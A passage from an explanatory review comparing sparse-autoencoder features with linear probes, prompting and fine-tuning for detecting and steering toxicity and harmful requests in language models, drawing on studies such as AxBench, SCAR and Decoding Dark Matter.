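Part of the problem is that the SAE loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the new data.

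The paper also suggests that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the SAE may have learned the right concepts badly. It adds that an SAE can represent an accidental pattern as cleanly as a real one, in which case using fewer features gives no protection. The result is strong evidence for probes on this task, but harmful intent only partly overlaps with toxicity.

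### Why one study favours SAE features

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They tested detection of jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxicity in five languages. Their SAE classifiers often beat both a linear probe on the last token's activations and logistic regression on weighted word counts (a bag of words).

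On multilingual toxicity, the reported F1 scores were 0.85–0.90 for a classifier using every SAE feature and 0.80–0.85 for the probe. Using only the 10, 20 or 50 features with the largest differences in mean activation lowered the SAE score to 0.75–0.80. But when the results were averaged over all layers and language pairs, these small selections had a higher F1 than the full SAE and varied less.

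The disagreement is most likely due to pooling. Gallifant and colleagues summed each feature's activations over the whole text for their SAE classifier, while their probe used only the last token. If an insult comes early in a long comment, the SAE classifier still receives the activations it caused, but the probe can detect it only if the model carried that information forward to the last token.

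Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much this matters. When all methods used only the last token, SAE classifiers won on 2.2% of the datasets in a smaller sample. When the SAE classifiers used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6%. The researchers then gave the baseline access to all tokens as well, with a probe that learns which tokens to use:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v) \qquad\qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

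The vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ determines what the probe detects at each token. Adding this baseline cut the SAE win rate to 8.7%, so more than half of the SAEs' apparent advantage had come from comparison with a weak baseline. Pooling matters less when the model already concentrates the relevant information in one place. Smith and colleagues found that it helped only slightly with harmful requests, perhaps because Gemma concentrates information about the request at the token that ends the user's turn.

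The amount of data probably matters less. Kantamneni and colleagues found no SAE advantage at any training set size from 2 to 1,024 texts, and Gallifant and colleagues reported better results for SAEs with both 10% and 100% of their training data. A classifier with a weight for each of 131,000 features may still benefit more from extra data than one with 128 features. Reducing activations to zero or one is also unlikely to explain the difference, because it did not significantly help when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it.

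Gallifant and colleagues cite an earlier, more favourable post by the same team. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the team's later results as "substantially more negative". The two studies are compatible if SAE features summarise a whole text well but no better than a probe with the same access to it. Running the token-weighting probe on the multilingual toxicity data would test this directly.

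### How the methods rank on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on detection and steering. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training texts, half written by a language model to include the concept. The detection test added difficult negative examples that used a related word in a different sense.

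| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a form of fine-tuning | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen on labelled text | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
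| Bag of words | 0.914 | – |

*Averages over the four layers. Full fine-tuning covers only Gemma-2-2B and the first 20 concepts.*

The two SAE rows show that feature selection makes a large difference to detection. Choosing the feature with the highest AUC on the labelled texts, instead of relying on Neuronpedia's descriptions, raised the average from 0.695 to 0.917. That only brought the SAE level with counting words, and the same selection did not improve steering.

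Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAE features. A probe looks for the direction that best separates the classes, and that direction can include activity that has nothing to do with the concept. If the two classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear classifier has the direction

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\big(\bar x^{\,\text{tox}} - \bar x^{\,\text{clean}}\big)$$

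Suppose toxic texts score one unit higher on a first coordinate and no higher on a second, and the two coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The difference in means is $(1, 0)$, but the best classifier points along $(1, -0.9)$. Subtracting most of the second coordinate cancels noise it shares with the first, which raises the AUC from 0.76 to 0.95. But steering along this direction also changes the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with toxicity.

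Wu and colleagues conclude that SAEs are not competitive on either task, and that activation-based steering methods are still far behind prompting and fine-tuning. They partly blame the SAE labels, which often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Their own method, ReFT-r1, learns one vector per concept by jointly training it to detect the concept and to make the model write about it. It did better than every other activation-based steering method.

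### Is the ranking fair to SAEs?

Discarding features with low output scores improves the SAE results considerably, but prompting still does much better. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got a larger improvement by relabelling the features. They ran posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, through Gemma-2-9B and matched each feature to one of the tags users had given the posts.

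For each feature and tag, they recorded the share of a post's tokens on which the feature fired and predicted the tag if that share passed a threshold. They scored the match with a version of F1 that fixes the assumed share of positive texts at $\pi_0$:

$$F_1^c = \frac{2r}{2r + \frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\,q + (1-r)}$$

Here $r$ is the share of posts with the tag that the feature identifies, and $q$ is the share of other posts that it wrongly flags. They set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, so false alarms lower the score sharply. A feature that catches 60% of the tagged posts and wrongly flags 2% of the others has an ordinary F1 of 0.74 on balanced data but scores only 0.06 with this $\pi_0$. The low value suits toxicity, which is rare on most websites.

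Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best-matching features for each website and chose a steering strength for each. On several websites, the features steered about as well as LoRA did in the original benchmark. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so features chosen only for matching labelled text did affect what the model wrote.

The comparison still favours SAEs because the method keeps only concepts that an SAE represents well. Someone trying to reduce toxicity can't choose another concept if the toxicity features are poor. Prompting also improved with the new labels and remained ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and see it as more useful for research than for products.

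AxBench also differs from detoxification because it measures whether a chat model adds a concept to its answers, not whether it removes one. In Goyal and colleagues' study, steering Gemma-2-2B with one SAE feature at the higher strengths reduced toxicity more than prompting did. Prompting may be a weaker baseline there because the model had to continue toxic text instead of following instructions.

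On toxicity, the SAE-based method STA did only slightly better than difference in means. Liu, Wang and Zou found that steering with a linear probe's direction barely helped, and linear probes also steered poorly on AxBench. These results suggest that choosing SAE features can improve on a simple steering vector, but the gain may be too small to justify training an SAE for this purpose alone.

### Building toxicity into training

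Two earlier projects changed how the SAE is trained, so that researchers would have less searching to do afterwards. The first, by Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, reserves one feature for toxicity from the start. Its training loss adds a classification term to the usual reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lVert \hat x - x \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2} + \text{CE}\big(\text{sigmoid}(h_0),\, y\big)$$

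Here $h_0$ is the reserved feature's value before the activation function, $y$ is the toxicity label between 0 and 1, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the prediction matches the label. Every token gets the label of the text it comes from. Neutral words such as "the" appear in both toxic and clean texts, so their labels should average out.

Since $h_0$ is a linear function of the activation, the classification term trains a linear probe inside the SAE. The SAE also learns a decoder vector for the feature, so researchers can steer the model by multiplying $h_0$ by a chosen factor, such as −100, before decoding.

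Härle and colleagues trained the SAE on one layer of Llama 3 8B, using RealToxicityPrompts with labels from Perspective. The reserved feature's activation rose steadily with toxicity, including on ToxicChat, which they had not used for training. A decision tree needed up to 98% fewer nodes to reach an F1 of 0.9 with this SAE than with an ordinary SAE trained without the labels. Steering with this SAE cut the toxicity of the model's continuations by about 15% on average and by up to 30% for highly toxic prompts, while benchmark scores barely changed. Steering with the ordinary SAE mostly produced repeated characters.

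These results show that the reserved feature works, but the study did not compare it with a linear probe or difference in means. The ordinary SAE was also a weak comparison because it was trained on the same small dataset rather than the broad text used for the open suites. Perspective supplied both the training labels and the steering scores, so its errors could affect both.

The second project, *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024), changes the training text. An SAE trained on general text tends to learn common topics first and may have no feature for a rare kind of abuse. The researchers start with a small seed set, such as toxic comments, retrieve similar texts from a large collection and train a specialised SAE on them. They also replace the average loss with a tilted one:

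$$\mathcal{L}_t = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\,\ell_i}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. When $t$ is close to zero, this is nearly the ordinary average. A larger $t$ gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples. For example, with losses of 1 and 3 and $t = 1$, the second example gets 88% of the weight during training.

The specialised SAEs captured more rare concepts than general ones. In a test on short biographies, using them to remove information about gender raised a classifier's accuracy on its worst group by 12.5%. The features are unlabelled, so researchers would still have to search for those related to toxicity, but more of the features should be relevant.

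Härle and colleagues followed SCAR with *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, which also uses labels to guide SAE features and adds a score for how well a feature isolates a concept. ReFT-r1 moves further toward supervision by dropping reconstruction. Wu and colleagues used it to build a dictionary of about 16,000 labelled concepts, and they point out that adding a concept doesn't require retraining the others.

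If the labels cover only English profanity, any method that uses them will probably produce a vector or feature that misses veiled threats, however well the training works. If researchers change the definition of toxicity, they have to train again, which takes little time for a probe but much longer for an SAE like SCAR's. With a general SAE, they only have to repeat the search.

### What can a general SAE add?

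Interpretability researchers disagree about how much the negative results count against SAEs. Marks argues that the DeepMind findings test a different claim. Even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers, because a classifier that uses only a few concepts won't necessarily generalise better. Marks sees SAEs as most useful when people know which pattern a classifier should ignore but have no data that isolates it. They can then read the features and switch off those that represent the pattern, such as features for group names in a toxicity detector.

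Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three tasks, using a language model to identify irrelevant features. Removing those features raised the AUC on changed data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the tasks, recovering a small part of the loss the change had caused. Marks also acknowledges that simply deleting gendered words worked well on a well-known test of this idea, removing gender bias from a classifier.

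Critics answer that if a method finds the model's real concepts, it should be useful for a task as important as detecting harm. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, saw the size of the gap between SAEs and probes as the main problem and would have accepted SAEs that came close. The team reduced its work on SAEs after these and other negative results. By late 2025, Nanda was recommending work that researchers can test on concrete tasks, citing a case in which simple steering had beaten more complex methods (*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, 2025).

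Peng, Movva and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides in *Position*. They argue that SAEs may be a poor choice for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. Toxicity is a known concept, which helps explain why probes do so well on it. The causes of toxicity inside a model are less familiar. Nobody would have collected labelled data for the toxic persona in GPT-4o or the "provocative" feature before learning that they existed.

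SAE features also make individual decisions easier to trace. A probe gives a single score, while an SAE classifier can show that a comment activated one feature for threats and another for a group's name. Researchers can study a probe by reading the passages it scores highest in a large collection of text, but those passages may reflect only the strongest pattern it detects.

Researchers can also use the two approaches together. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training the probe that reached 0.999. They doubt they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone.
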